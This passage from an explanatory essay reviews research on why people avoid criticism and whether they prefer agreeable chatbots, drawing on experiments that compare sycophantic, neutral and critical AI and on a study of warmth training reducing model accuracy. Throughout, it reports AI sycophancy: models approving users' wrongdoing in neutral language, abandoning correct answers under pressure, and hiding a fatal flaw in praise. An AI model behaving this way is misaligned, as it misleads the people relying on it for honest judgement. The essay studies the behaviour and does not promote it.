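Eil and Rao's results seem to contradict the model. Their participants avoided the full result after a bad hint, when people in the model should be most eager to hear more. The model could still fit if the hint left participants only just satisfied with themselves, so that more news could easily disappoint them but would hardly delight them. Golman and colleagues describe another explanation, in which people think about bad news more once it is confirmed, so they have a reason to avoid confirming a suspicion. This explanation fits Eil and Rao's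 participants better. It also fits the people in Trope and Neter's experiment who seemed to lose interest in feedback when they expected the worst.

### When ignorance helps people keep going

Criticism can also do harm by making people give up. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, give three reasons to prefer a flattering view of oneself to an accurate one. A flattering view is pleasant, and losing it is the ego cost described earlier. It may also help people convince others of their abilities. The paper puts most emphasis on the third reason, that confidence helps people start difficult projects and persist with them.

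The argument depends on weak willpower. Suppose a student is deciding whether to enter an essay competition. Writing the essay would take $30 worth of effort, and winning would bring him $100 later. When he plans ahead, he thinks the essay is worth writing if his chance of winning is above 30%. But when he sits down to write, he counts later rewards at only 60% of their value, so he will do the work only if his chance is above 50%. If his real chance is 40%, he will abandon an essay he had good reason to write.

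He thinks his chance is 55%, and his teacher could tell him whether it is really 40% or 70%, which are equally likely. If he doesn't ask, he will write the essay, with an expected gain of 0.55 × 100 − 30 = $25. If he asks, he will write it only after good news, and his expected gain falls to 0.5 × (70 − 30) = $20. The teacher's accurate, free information would therefore leave him $5 worse off, judged by the standards he had when he made his plan.

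This loss arises because the instrumental value of the news has become negative. None of it is ego cost, because it doesn't depend on how the student feels about the news. The standard result fails here because he can't make his later, lazier self ignore what the teacher told him.

However, avoiding criticism can also keep people working on hopeless projects. If the teacher could instead tell the student whether his chance was 10% or 100%, asking would raise his expected gain from $25 to $35, because he wouldn't waste effort on an essay that would probably fail. Avoiding criticism is therefore reasonable when the worst likely verdict is discouraging but the project would still be worth finishing. The meal-box founder is in the opposite position, because working harder would only sell more boxes at a $5 loss each.

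Some experimental evidence suggests that confidence changes behaviour. Möbius and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about their ability affected whether they entered a competition. In *Beliefs and actions* (2018), raising people's confidence changed how they chose between jobs with different pay schemes. But these results concern what people take on, and the student's problem is whether he will persist.

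Bénabou and Tirole also point out a drawback of shutting out bad news. Someone who habitually forgets criticism can't take full comfort in the praise he remembers, because he would remember mostly praise whether or not he deserved it. They quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that conflicted with his general results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

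### Avoidance outside the laboratory

Golman and colleagues call avoidance active only when people know that the information exists and either have free access to it or would refuse it even if it were free. A founder who has a bad feeling about her prices and closes the spreadsheet is actively avoiding information, unlike one who has never suspected a problem.

Investors often behave like the second founder. They check their retirement accounts less after the stock market falls, which researchers call the ostrich effect. After it rises, they are more likely to log in several times over a weekend, even though the market is closed and their balances can't have changed. Managers avoid contrary arguments too. In one experiment, managers from German firms decided whether a company should relocate, then joined groups of five that could request more arguments for either side. Every group requested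 more arguments for the majority's view than against it, and the imbalance was greatest in groups whose members all agreed and so had the most to learn from an objection.

People can also avoid information they already have. Golman and colleagues list inattention, biased interpretation and forgetting as ways to do this. Someone might ask a chatbot for criticism and then skim the part that hurts. In a record of requests, this would look like demand for criticism.

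Medical testing gives the clearest evidence that people are more willing to hear bad news they can use. When researchers asked people whether they would take a test for a disease, between 33% and 47% were willing if no treatment existed, and between 80% and 93% were willing if one did. Their willingness did not depend on how common the disease was or how accurate the test was. This suggests that most people accept bad news when they can do something about it. But people sometimes avoid even useful news. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing, although they need treatment more.

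The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* describes a study in which people overwhelmingly preferred sources whose good news was rare but precise and whose bad news was frequent but imprecise. The critic in the $300 example is the opposite. He reports a flaw only 30% of the time and is always right when he does, but his more frequent clean reports leave a 14% chance that the plan is flawed. People seem to prefer a critic who often expresses vague doubts, which leave room for hope, and whose rare approval they can trust completely.

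People often do not avoid bad news, and they sometimes want information they cannot use. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, participants paid to learn a fact that could not have changed their best decision. Golman and colleagues attribute such behaviour to curiosity, which can lead people to seek even news they expect to dislike. A writer might read a review out of curiosity, for example, even though the book is already in the shops and it is too late to revise it. The formula above omits curiosity, so it may underestimate demand for criticism.

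People may also overestimate how much bad news will hurt. The ego cost in the formula is a forecast, and people may choose differently if they decide well in advance. Golman and colleagues observe that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. One study followed patients after bowel surgery. Those who learned that their operation was irreversible grew happier over six months, until they were as satisfied with life as the general population. Those whose operation might one day be reversed began slightly happier but became steadily less happy. The patients had not chosen what to know, and a bad review is a much smaller blow than a permanent colostomy. But if people can adapt to a settled loss of that size, someone who pays $60 to avoid a verdict on a poem may be avoiding pain that would soon have faded.

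## Which AI do people choose when one agrees and another objects?

If criticism hurts people's egos, they should like an AI less for criticising them, unless they find the criticism useful enough to make up for it. Researchers have tested this by having people talk to more and less agreeable chatbots and then rate them or choose between them. The results seem to conflict. People discussing a quarrel or a personal problem tended to prefer a chatbot that took their side, but people making small decisions for money slightly preferred the less agreeable chatbot.

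Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported an early sign that people prefer agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to Naveed and Fain's summary, people comparing AI responses can favour those that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. In the later experiments, people talked to the AI themselves, often about something they had done or written.

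### Quarrels and personal problems

Cheng and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* in March 2026, with 2,405 American participants in all. Their 2025 preprint covered only two of them, with 1,604 participants, so older accounts give slightly different figures.

In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. One endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was instructed to disapprove. On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the approving chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 0.43 points more and its integrity 0.45 points more.

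These gaps are modest. The 0.46-point difference in quality ratings was a 9% increase, which implies that the disapproving chatbot scored about 5 out of 7. By the same calculation, its users' willingness to come back averaged between 4.5 and 5, so people who had just heard an AI condemn their behaviour were still fairly willing to ask it for advice again.

That chatbot condemned people whatever they had done. The other two experiments came closer to testing fair criticism. Their 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, all of which the community had decided against the writer. Each participant then read one reply, which either approved of the writer's conduct or said it was wrong. The critical reply was probably accurate, since it agreed with the community. Participants still rated the approving reply higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment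 and 0.90 in the other, and they were 0.83 and 0.96 points more willing to return to whoever or whatever had written it.

Hurt pride doesn't fully explain this result. Participants had not done anything wrong themselves, yet the gaps were larger than in the conversations about real quarrels. Participants may have sided with the character they were playing, or a single written verdict may seem harsher than eight rounds of discussion.

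People listened to the criticism even though they liked it less. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot were also more convinced that they had been in the right, scoring about one point higher on a seven-point scale.

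The wording of AI replies may be one reason participants called both chatbots objective about equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Models rarely wrote that a user was right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. One user had told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, which was a lie, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the behavior unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The user could easily mistake this reply for a balanced assessment.

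Conversations about politics had a similar result. In experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included one, and they also studied what people wanted before they talked to an AI. They asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important it would be to receive various kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Care and understanding mattered much more to people when it came from a close person than from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations), as did validation (by 0.64). They valued practical advice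 and new perspectives about equally from both. So people do not especially look to an AI for validation. The researchers did not ask about criticism directly, although some participants may have had it in mind when they rated new perspectives.

The researchers then had 391 other people discuss a personal situation with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. People rated the affirming one 0.54 standard deviations higher for care and understanding and 0.73 higher for validation. It also left them more certain about what to do. But they rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. Since the added validation didn't seem to users to come with worse advice, even someone who came only for advice would have a reason to choose the affirming chatbot, unless they could tell that it was leaving out objections.

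In a third experiment, 500 people tried all three of the team's chatbots, labelled Model A, Model B and Model C. They exchanged three messages with each about a personal situation, then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. They chose the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. Neither the order in which people tried the chatbots nor the topic made a significant difference.

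The paper's test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging chatbots, but it doesn't show which of the two was more popular. Either way, at least a fifth of participants most wanted to continue with the challenging one. That is a large minority for a company to ignore, and an average rating would hide it. People also disagreed about which chatbot was useful. Those who chose the affirming one stressed how well it understood them, but they were about as likely as the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

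It is less clear what the majority was rejecting. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers took a model's ordinary answer and had an AI remove any language that validated the user. Despite the shared instructions on tone, the edited answers may still have seemed colder than a commercial chatbot's. The challenging chatbot had hidden instructions to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning, which could lead it to look for faults in sound reasoning too. Participants could not choose a chatbot that was supportive by default and objected only when something was wrong. The conversations were also very short, although participants in the team's three-week study kept rating the affirming chatbot as more helpful.

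### Opinions and people's own writing

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model: their objective chatbot, a baseline, and two instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. They had 200 people each talk to one version about whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

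People liked the objective version least. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with it averaged 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Trust averaged 3.73, compared with 4.26. It trailed the baseline most, by 0.78 points after statistical adjustment, on whether people felt the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully. Its average scores were still closer to "agree" than to neutral, so most people probably did not have a bad experience.

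Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The strongly sycophantic version was so compliant that it ended up with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 81.9% for the objective version. Participants in the policy discussions had little chance to notice this, because the questions were matters of opinion.

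For the same reason, the discussions were an imperfect test of demand for candid criticism. A person who supports a four-day week has not made an error that an honest critic must correct, although their argument may be flawed. The objective version also differed from the others in manner, because its instructions told it to skip unnecessary praise, get to the point quickly and mention flawed assumptions even if nobody had asked. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. The large gap in respect suggests that manner mattered, but some people may feel disrespected by any disagreement. Tone can also work against a sycophantic AI. Conlon and Schwardmann report that in an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026), agreement increased trust when it came without flattery.

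Naveed and Fain also ran an experiment on criticism of people's own work. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to an electronics shop that had sent them cheaper headphones than they had ordered, and one to a property manager about upstairs neighbours who held loud gatherings past midnight. Participants first drafted each email without help, and the researchers disabled pasting so that they had to type it. They then had to ask one of the four chatbots for feedback at least twice and revise the draft before submitting it. The chatbot could point out problems with clarity, grammar, tone or missing information, but it was not allowed to rewrite the email. A different AI model graded the first and last drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which draft it was grading or which chatbot had given the feedback.

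People who received feedback from the objective version added an average of 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 8.9 for the baseline, 8.8 for the strongly sycophantic version and 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic version. Only the difference between the objective and mildly sycophantic versions was statistically significant. Grades rose by 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version, 0.29 with the baseline and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic version, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. More candid feedback may therefore have led people to write more without making their emails noticeably better.

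Naveed and Fain did not ask these participants how they liked the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people welcomed criticism of their writing. The closest measure of demand is how long they kept talking to the chatbot. They had to ask for feedback twice per email and averaged about three exchanges, with no significant difference between the versions, so there is no sign that people with the objective version gave up sooner. But they had agreed to complete the task for pay, so most would probably have put up with some unwelcome remarks.

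The email task also had low stakes. Nobody was going to send the emails, and participants received the same $6.67 however well they wrote. Almost two-thirds rated their English as advanced. Criticism therefore had little practical value for them and probably did little to hurt their pride. All four chatbots also received the same list of problems they could point out, which may have made the sycophantic versions more critical than they would otherwise have been.

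A separate test of the four versions shows more clearly how an AI's criticism depends on what people tell it about their work. Using a method from Sharma and colleagues, Naveed and Fain gave each version poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a comment from the user. When the user said they had written the piece, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with 64.4% for the objective version. When the user said they really liked the piece, the figures were 94.7% and 65.2%. An unbiased reviewer would score about 50%. So the meal-box founder would probably get a more candid review of her plan if she did not mention that she wrote it or liked it, even from a chatbot told to be objective.

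In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Jessica Bo and colleagues had 24 novices work on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The novices rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher on some measures: offering alternative ideas, how much they felt they had improved, and how engaged they were. The problems had solutions that either worked or didn't, so participants had some chance to see whether an objection was useful.

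However, one participant brought the less sycophantic chatbot a mistaken theory about what had gone wrong. The chatbot corrected the theory and suggested changes to the code. The participant dismissed the correction, did not make the changes and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because they still believed its diagnosis was wrong. Another participant noticed that the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas, but blamed this on not having asked open-ended questions. With only 24 participants, the experiment is weak evidence about what most users prefer. But these cases illustrate how ratings can favour an agreeable AI even among people who want to solve their problem, because users may mark down an accurate critic or blame themselves for what an agreeable AI leaves out.

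### Small decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann studied a much wider range of situations, and they gave people's choice of chatbot real consequences. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made 10 decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, and how to divide an investment between a savings account and a fund. Others involved estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Many of the decisions affected participants' pay.

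Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking for up to four minutes with either the baseline chatbot or the more sycophantic version. On average, 62% of the baseline's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The baseline objected gently. For example, it told one person who was leaning towards taking on more counting jobs that this could increase their earnings, but warned them not to overcommit because repetitive work can feel longer than expected.

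Afterwards, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. Both differences are tiny but statistically significant. When asked whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, participants chose the same one about 65% of the time. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower after a conversation with the more sycophantic version.

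The 1.5-point fall is weak evidence that people dislike extra agreement, since it is significant only at the 10% level. It is stronger evidence that they don't want more, because given the margin of error, the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 3 points and almost no change. Participants cared more about which model they were using. They chose to keep GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 points, and found it more useful and enjoyable.

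People did not seem to mind that the baseline chatbot changed their decisions. Compared with having no conversation, talking to it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made their answers more accurate where there was a correct one. The more sycophantic version did not reduce the gap significantly. People still rated the baseline slightly higher, which suggests they wanted more than confirmation.

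Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants, before each decision except the last, whether they would rather talk to an AI about this decision or a later one. People were keener to talk when the task had a correct answer or was complex, and less keen when it raised a moral question or depended on what someone else would do. They tended to ask for a conversation about decisions where they later found the chatbot more useful and enjoyable. The researchers found no sign that people asked for one where the chatbot was most likely to push them further the way they were already leaning.

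This pattern suggests that people go to an AI largely for advice that helps them achieve their goals. But participants were only choosing between tasks in an experiment, so the result does not show that people avoid asking AI about moral or personal matters. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

Companies might still make their models more sycophantic if that were profitable. To see whether this was happening, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and had an AI count the supporting and opposing arguments in each first reply. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version, which people had liked less.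 The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. If the slight upward drift in their data continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as that version.

Companies may have arrived at this level because users like it, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, or because they train their models in similar ways. The messages were about small economic decisions, so the scan is also weak evidence of how models respond to someone who has just had a fight with their partner. That difference seems to matter, since Anthropic's classifier flagged conversations about relationships as sycophantic far more often than average.

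### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers compared different things. The table lists the main comparisons, with the more agreeable chatbot first.

| Experiment | Subject | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A real quarrel | Approves about as often as commercial models | Instructed to disapprove | People rated the approving one higher |
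| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-way choice | A personal problem | Instructed to affirm | Neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose the affirming one |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Baseline | Instructed to be objective | People rated the baseline higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Instructed to be sycophantic | Baseline | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Small decisions, often for money | Instructed to support the user's leaning | Baseline | People slightly preferred the baseline |

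People rated chatbots lower when they were less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, but no higher when they were more agreeable. Users may prefer a middle level of agreement that ordinary chatbots already provide, which Conlon and Schwardmann call the users' "bliss point". The three-way choice is consistent with this explanation but is a weaker test of it, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not include an unmodified chatbot.

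These studies don't show which level of agreeableness satisfies users most. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test any version less agreeable than their baseline. Naveed and Fain did, but their objective version agreed with users much less often than the baseline and was also brisker. People might be happiest with something between those two versions. Satisfaction might also level off once a chatbot is agreeable enough, instead of falling again. Naveed and Fain's results fit a plateau slightly better, because their sycophantic versions did about as well as the baseline. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit a gentle decline.

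Familiarity could also explain why people like the baseline. Half of the participants in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions used AI chatbots every day, so they may have judged each version by what they were used to. In that case, the level of candor people prefer could shift if companies made their models more candid, and today's ratings would be a poor guide to what people would want a year later.

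The kind of problem may matter too. An AI that criticises how someone treated a friend is judging their character, whereas one that questions how many counting jobs to accept is hardly judging them. Criticism should therefore hurt people's egos more when it concerns a quarrel. Its practical value may also be harder to see, because people aren't scored on how well they handle a friendship. This would explain why people favoured approval in personal matters but not in paid decisions or technical problems. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may affect people's choices more when their identity or ego is at stake.

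However, this explanation doesn't easily account for the policy discussions, where people liked the objective chatbot less even though the subject was plastic packaging or the working week. Political opinions can be part of how people see themselves, but these questions seem less personal than a quarrel. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the comparison, researchers would need to use the same chatbots for both kinds of problem. Naveed and Fain came close by using the same four versions for opinions and emails, but they collected satisfaction ratings only for the opinions.

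Two comparisons that these experiments left out could help distinguish the two explanations. One would have people discuss a quarrel with either an ordinary chatbot or an even more approving one. They should like the more approving one no better if people want a middle level of approval, but should like it more if people mainly want approval in personal matters. The other would have people make a small decision for money with either an ordinary chatbot or a more critical one. They should like the more critical one less if ordinary chatbots are already at the middle level, but might like it more if the stakes make criticism welcome.

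A chatbot can agree with most of what someone says and still mention the one thing that is badly wrong, so even firm evidence that people prefer a middle level of agreement would not show how much candid criticism they want. Suppose two chatbots are equally supportive of the meal-box founder's recipes and choice of suppliers, but one tells her that each box loses $5 and the other objects to the colour of her logo. They would get similar scores for agreement, but only the first would stop her from resigning to run a business that loses money. The researchers measured how often their chatbots agreed, approved or raised opposing arguments, but not whether people preferred an AI that found the most serious flaw.

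## Is criticism easier to accept from a machine, or in a kinder tone?

The meal-box founder could hear about the $5 loss from her former boss or from a chatbot, and either could put it kindly or coldly. Source and tone might both affect whether she asks, how much the answer hurts and whether she changes her prices. A chatbot has the advantage that she can ask it without looking unsure of herself in front of someone she respects. But if she doesn't care what a chatbot thinks of her, she may also take its criticism less seriously.

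### Asking a machine

Kluger and Adler (1993), in *Person- versus computer-mediated feedback*, found that people were more likely to ask for feedback from a computer than from a person. They gave some participants feedback automatically, others only when they asked, and a third group none. Feedback from a person made participants perform worse than when a person was present but gave no feedback. Feedback lowered motivation whether it came from a person or a computer.

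*The Effects of Information Technology and the Perceived Mood*, another laboratory experiment from 1993, helps explain the preference. People asked for feedback more often through a computer than face to face, whether the computer generated the feedback or only passed it on. Much of their reluctance to ask may come from having to face someone. If so, the founder might find it easier to ask her old boss for criticism by email than in person.

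People give similar reasons for turning to chatbots. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), one participant said asking other people for help made him feel embarrassed, as if he owed them a favour. Most participants also said friends and family tended to support them unconditionally when they asked about a relationship, which discouraged them from questioning their own judgement. A chatbot may not be much more critical, given how often Anthropic found Claude to be sycophantic about relationships.

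MIT Sloan describes research in which clients who felt ashamed, for instance about running up credit card debt on frivolous purchases, were more likely to prefer an AI adviser, even when they thought a human would be more competent.

A chatbot spares people embarrassment only if the conversation stays private. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers did a task with AI help, then chose which of three good qualities their feedback to future employers should emphasise. Among those who had reason to worry that employers would see how much they relied on AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, more than twice the share in the control group. An employee whose manager can read her chats may therefore be almost as reluctant to ask a chatbot as to ask a colleague.

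### Taking criticism from a machine

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied 265 recently hired call-centre employees at a large financial company in Asia, whose job was to phone people behind on their loans. Every day for a month, each employee received an email that pointed out mistakes in the previous day's calls, such as vague information or insults, and suggested what to say instead. An AI system reviewed some employees' calls, and an experienced manager reviewed the others'. The company also chose at random whether the email named the AI or a manager as its source, so some employees received AI comments attributed to a manager, and others received a manager's comments attributed to the AI.

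Employees who received the AI's comments collected 12.9% more money than those who received a manager's. But employees whose emails named the AI as the source collected 5.4% less than those whose emails named a manager, regardless of who had reviewed the calls.

The AI was the harsher critic. It found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, and suggested more ways to correct each one. The researchers also counted how many mistakes from an employee's first week had disappeared by the fourth:

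| Who reviewed the calls | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Manager | 6.3 | 5.3 |

The AI's name on the email made employees correct fewer mistakes. Even so, employees who knew the feedback came from an AI corrected more than twice as many mistakes as those who knew it came from a manager. The AI had found more mistakes to begin with, which biases this comparison in its favour, but the difference in money collected supports the same conclusion.

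In a survey, employees who thought their feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them. The founder doesn't have that reason to fear a chatbot that reviews her business plan, so the 5.4% loss may overstate how much people discount criticism from an AI they chose to consult.

In later experiments, researchers kept the criticism almost identical and changed only its source. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three of these experiments, with 772 employees in China and the United States. In the first two, participants imagined receiving a report that their work was late, full of errors and among the worst 30% in their department. In the third, participants suggested ideas for a staff coffee area, then received a made-up verdict that ranked them in the bottom 30%.

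In all three experiments, participants felt more ashamed when the criticism came from a boss, but they lost more confidence in their abilities when it came from an AI. Among the American participants, confidence averaged 2.63 out of 5 after criticism from an AI and 3.45 after the same criticism from a boss. Li and colleagues suggest that people see an AI's criticism as objective but can attribute a boss's to personal bias. The difference in confidence was significant only among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, or whom the researchers had led to believe they were.

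This casts some doubt on the idea that people take criticism less seriously when it comes from a machine. A founder who asks a chatbot may avoid the shame of disappointing her old boss, but find it harder to dismiss the criticism as personal dislike. Shame and lost confidence both made participants more inclined to withdraw from work, for example by thinking about staying away. The two effects were similar in size, so neither human nor machine criticism had a clear advantage.

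Li and colleagues seem to contradict Tong and colleagues, who found that employees trusted feedback less if they thought an AI had produced it. The results differ possibly because Tong's call-centre employees could compare each comment with a transcript of what they had said, while Li's participants had only a ranking. People may also have come to trust AI more since 2021.

Criticism from a machine can cause other kinds of displeasure. In *Shame or Anger?* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 265 people in China read about an employee who received a bad review and judged how the employee would feel. They expected less shame if the review came from an AI than from a boss (2.88 against 3.57 on a five-point scale), but slightly more anger (2.25 against 2.05). Since they were guessing at a stranger's feelings, the small difference in anger is weak evidence of how they would react themselves.

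Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, found a larger drawback. They showed 192 Hungarian employees the same imaginary review, which praised their punctuality and asked them to pay more attention in joint discussions. Employees who read that their manager had written it rated their willingness to correct the problem at 6.02 out of 7 on average. The average was 4.43 among those who read that the manager had sent an AI's text unchanged. When the manager had written the review and used AI to polish it, the average was 5.56, not significantly lower than for the manager alone. Participants may have resented a manager who didn't make the effort to write to them, a reaction that would not apply to a chatbot they had consulted themselves.

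Students are closer to the founder's position, because they usually get feedback in order to learn. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated AI feedback as fairer, more useful and more acceptable when they mistook it for a human's. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people a programming tutorial in which an AI wrote all the feedback, but told a third of them that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this, or were unsure, spent 0.61 standard deviations more time on their work than people who knew the feedback came from an AI and had waited equally long for it.

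However, 23 of the 50 people in the "human" group did not believe the story, and they spent less time and wrote simpler programs than people who knew the truth. It is hard to say how much the label caused either result, because trusting people may also be more diligent. The difference in time also fell short of the stricter statistical standard that Morris and Maes had set because they were testing several outcomes. They also cite an analysis of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in how well students performed after AI and human feedback. People may discount criticism from an AI somewhat, but the discount seems small enough that a more thorough critic could easily make up for it.

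Praise from a machine also affects people. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people felt better after a computer flattered them, and rated the computer more highly, even when they recognised that the flattery was insincere or inaccurate. Developers of a critical chatbot therefore can't assume that users will lose interest in a flattering one once they recognise the flattery.

### Friendliness without agreement

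Many experiments compare a warm, agreeable chatbot with a brisk, critical one. Suppose users rate the first 4.4 out of 5 on average and the second 3.8. A warm, critical chatbot would get 4.4 if users care only about tone, 3.8 if they care only about agreement, and 4.1 if both matter equally and independently. The two ratings fit all three explanations, so a company can't tell from them whether to make its critical chatbot kinder or less critical. The low ratings for respect that Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot received are hard to interpret for the same reason.

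Users' reactions to tone may also depend on how often the chatbot agrees with them. They might enjoy compliments from a chatbot that sometimes disagrees with them, but find the same compliments suspicious from one that never does. To find out, researchers have to test all four combinations of tone and agreement.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, did so with 224 Americans, each of whom discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots for about six minutes. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two of them then took the person's side, mentioning only benefits to supporters and only risks to sceptics, while the other two kept giving both sides. Within each pair, one chatbot was warm and complimentary and the other avoided praise and emotion. Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

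| | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot complimented people, they found it more authentic if it also gave both sides, but without compliments, they found it more authentic if it agreed with them. Participants who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. In the researchers' analysis, this affected how reliable they thought it was, how attached to it they felt and whether they meant to keep using it. Compliments also increased trust by making the chatbot feel more like human company.

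The friendly chatbot that gave both sides seemed about as authentic as the neutral one that agreed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a kind critic. But participants were more irritated and looked harder for flaws when the chatbot kept giving both sides, and its tone did not significantly change this overall.

A chatbot that agrees with users in a neutral tone is more worrying than one that flatters them. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that it is much harder to detect an AI that adapts its opinions in a neutral tone. A founder who distrusts compliments might be taken in by a businesslike report that endorses everything she has planned.

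The experiment has weaknesses. The differences in authenticity were at most about half a point, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and politeness and the neutral ones 4.81. The instructions for the complimentary chatbots also suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which express agreement as well as warmth. Finally, listing the pros and cons of driverless cars is different from telling people they have made a mistake, so people might react differently to a friendly chatbot that corrects them.

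### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Companies can offer kind criticism only if they can make a model warmer without making it less honest. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that this is hard to do. They rewrote 3,667 AI replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

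The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. A warm model may therefore be least reliable for someone who is both upset and mistaken, such as a founder who writes that she will be heartbroken if her plan doesn't work.

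The training did not seem to damage the models' knowledge. With one exception, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so training on a new style does not by itself make a model less accurate. When the researchers instructed two models to be warm, without training them, errors also tended to rise, but less consistently.

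The paper notes that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up a link between sounding caring and avoiding correction. Developers might be able to break that link by training models on friendly replies that also correct the user. The study trained models to be warm but did not try this. All five of its models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

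Some evidence suggests that current methods can produce kind criticism, at least when mistakes are easy to check. Morris and Maes instructed their model, Claude Sonnet 4, to mix encouragement with specific corrections. It told one learner that all the corners of a triangle had the same coordinates, so the program would draw a single point, and suggested using three different pairs. The learner rated this feedback 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Later, it told the same learner that a mouse click correctly changed a variable, but that nothing on the screen used that variable. The learner rated this comment 5 out of 5. These are only two examples, and few people are as attached to a programming exercise as to a business or a marriage, but the model was able to encourage the learner while pointing out the error.

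### One criticism, three wordings

A chatbot could tell the founder about her prices in several ways.

- Blunt: "Each box sells for $40 and costs $45, so you lose $5 on every sale. Don't resign until you've fixed this."
- Warm and complete: "The recipes are good, but please look at the price before you give notice. Each box sells for $40, while ingredients cost $31 and delivery $14. You'd lose $5 on every box, and selling more would only increase the loss. You could charge more or look for cheaper delivery, and I'm happy to work through either with you."
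- Warm, with the fault buried: "What a wonderful plan! Your love of food comes through on every page. As you grow, you may want to keep an eye on margins and delivery costs, but you've clearly thought this through."

The third version mentions costs, but she could read it carefully and still not know that she will lose money.

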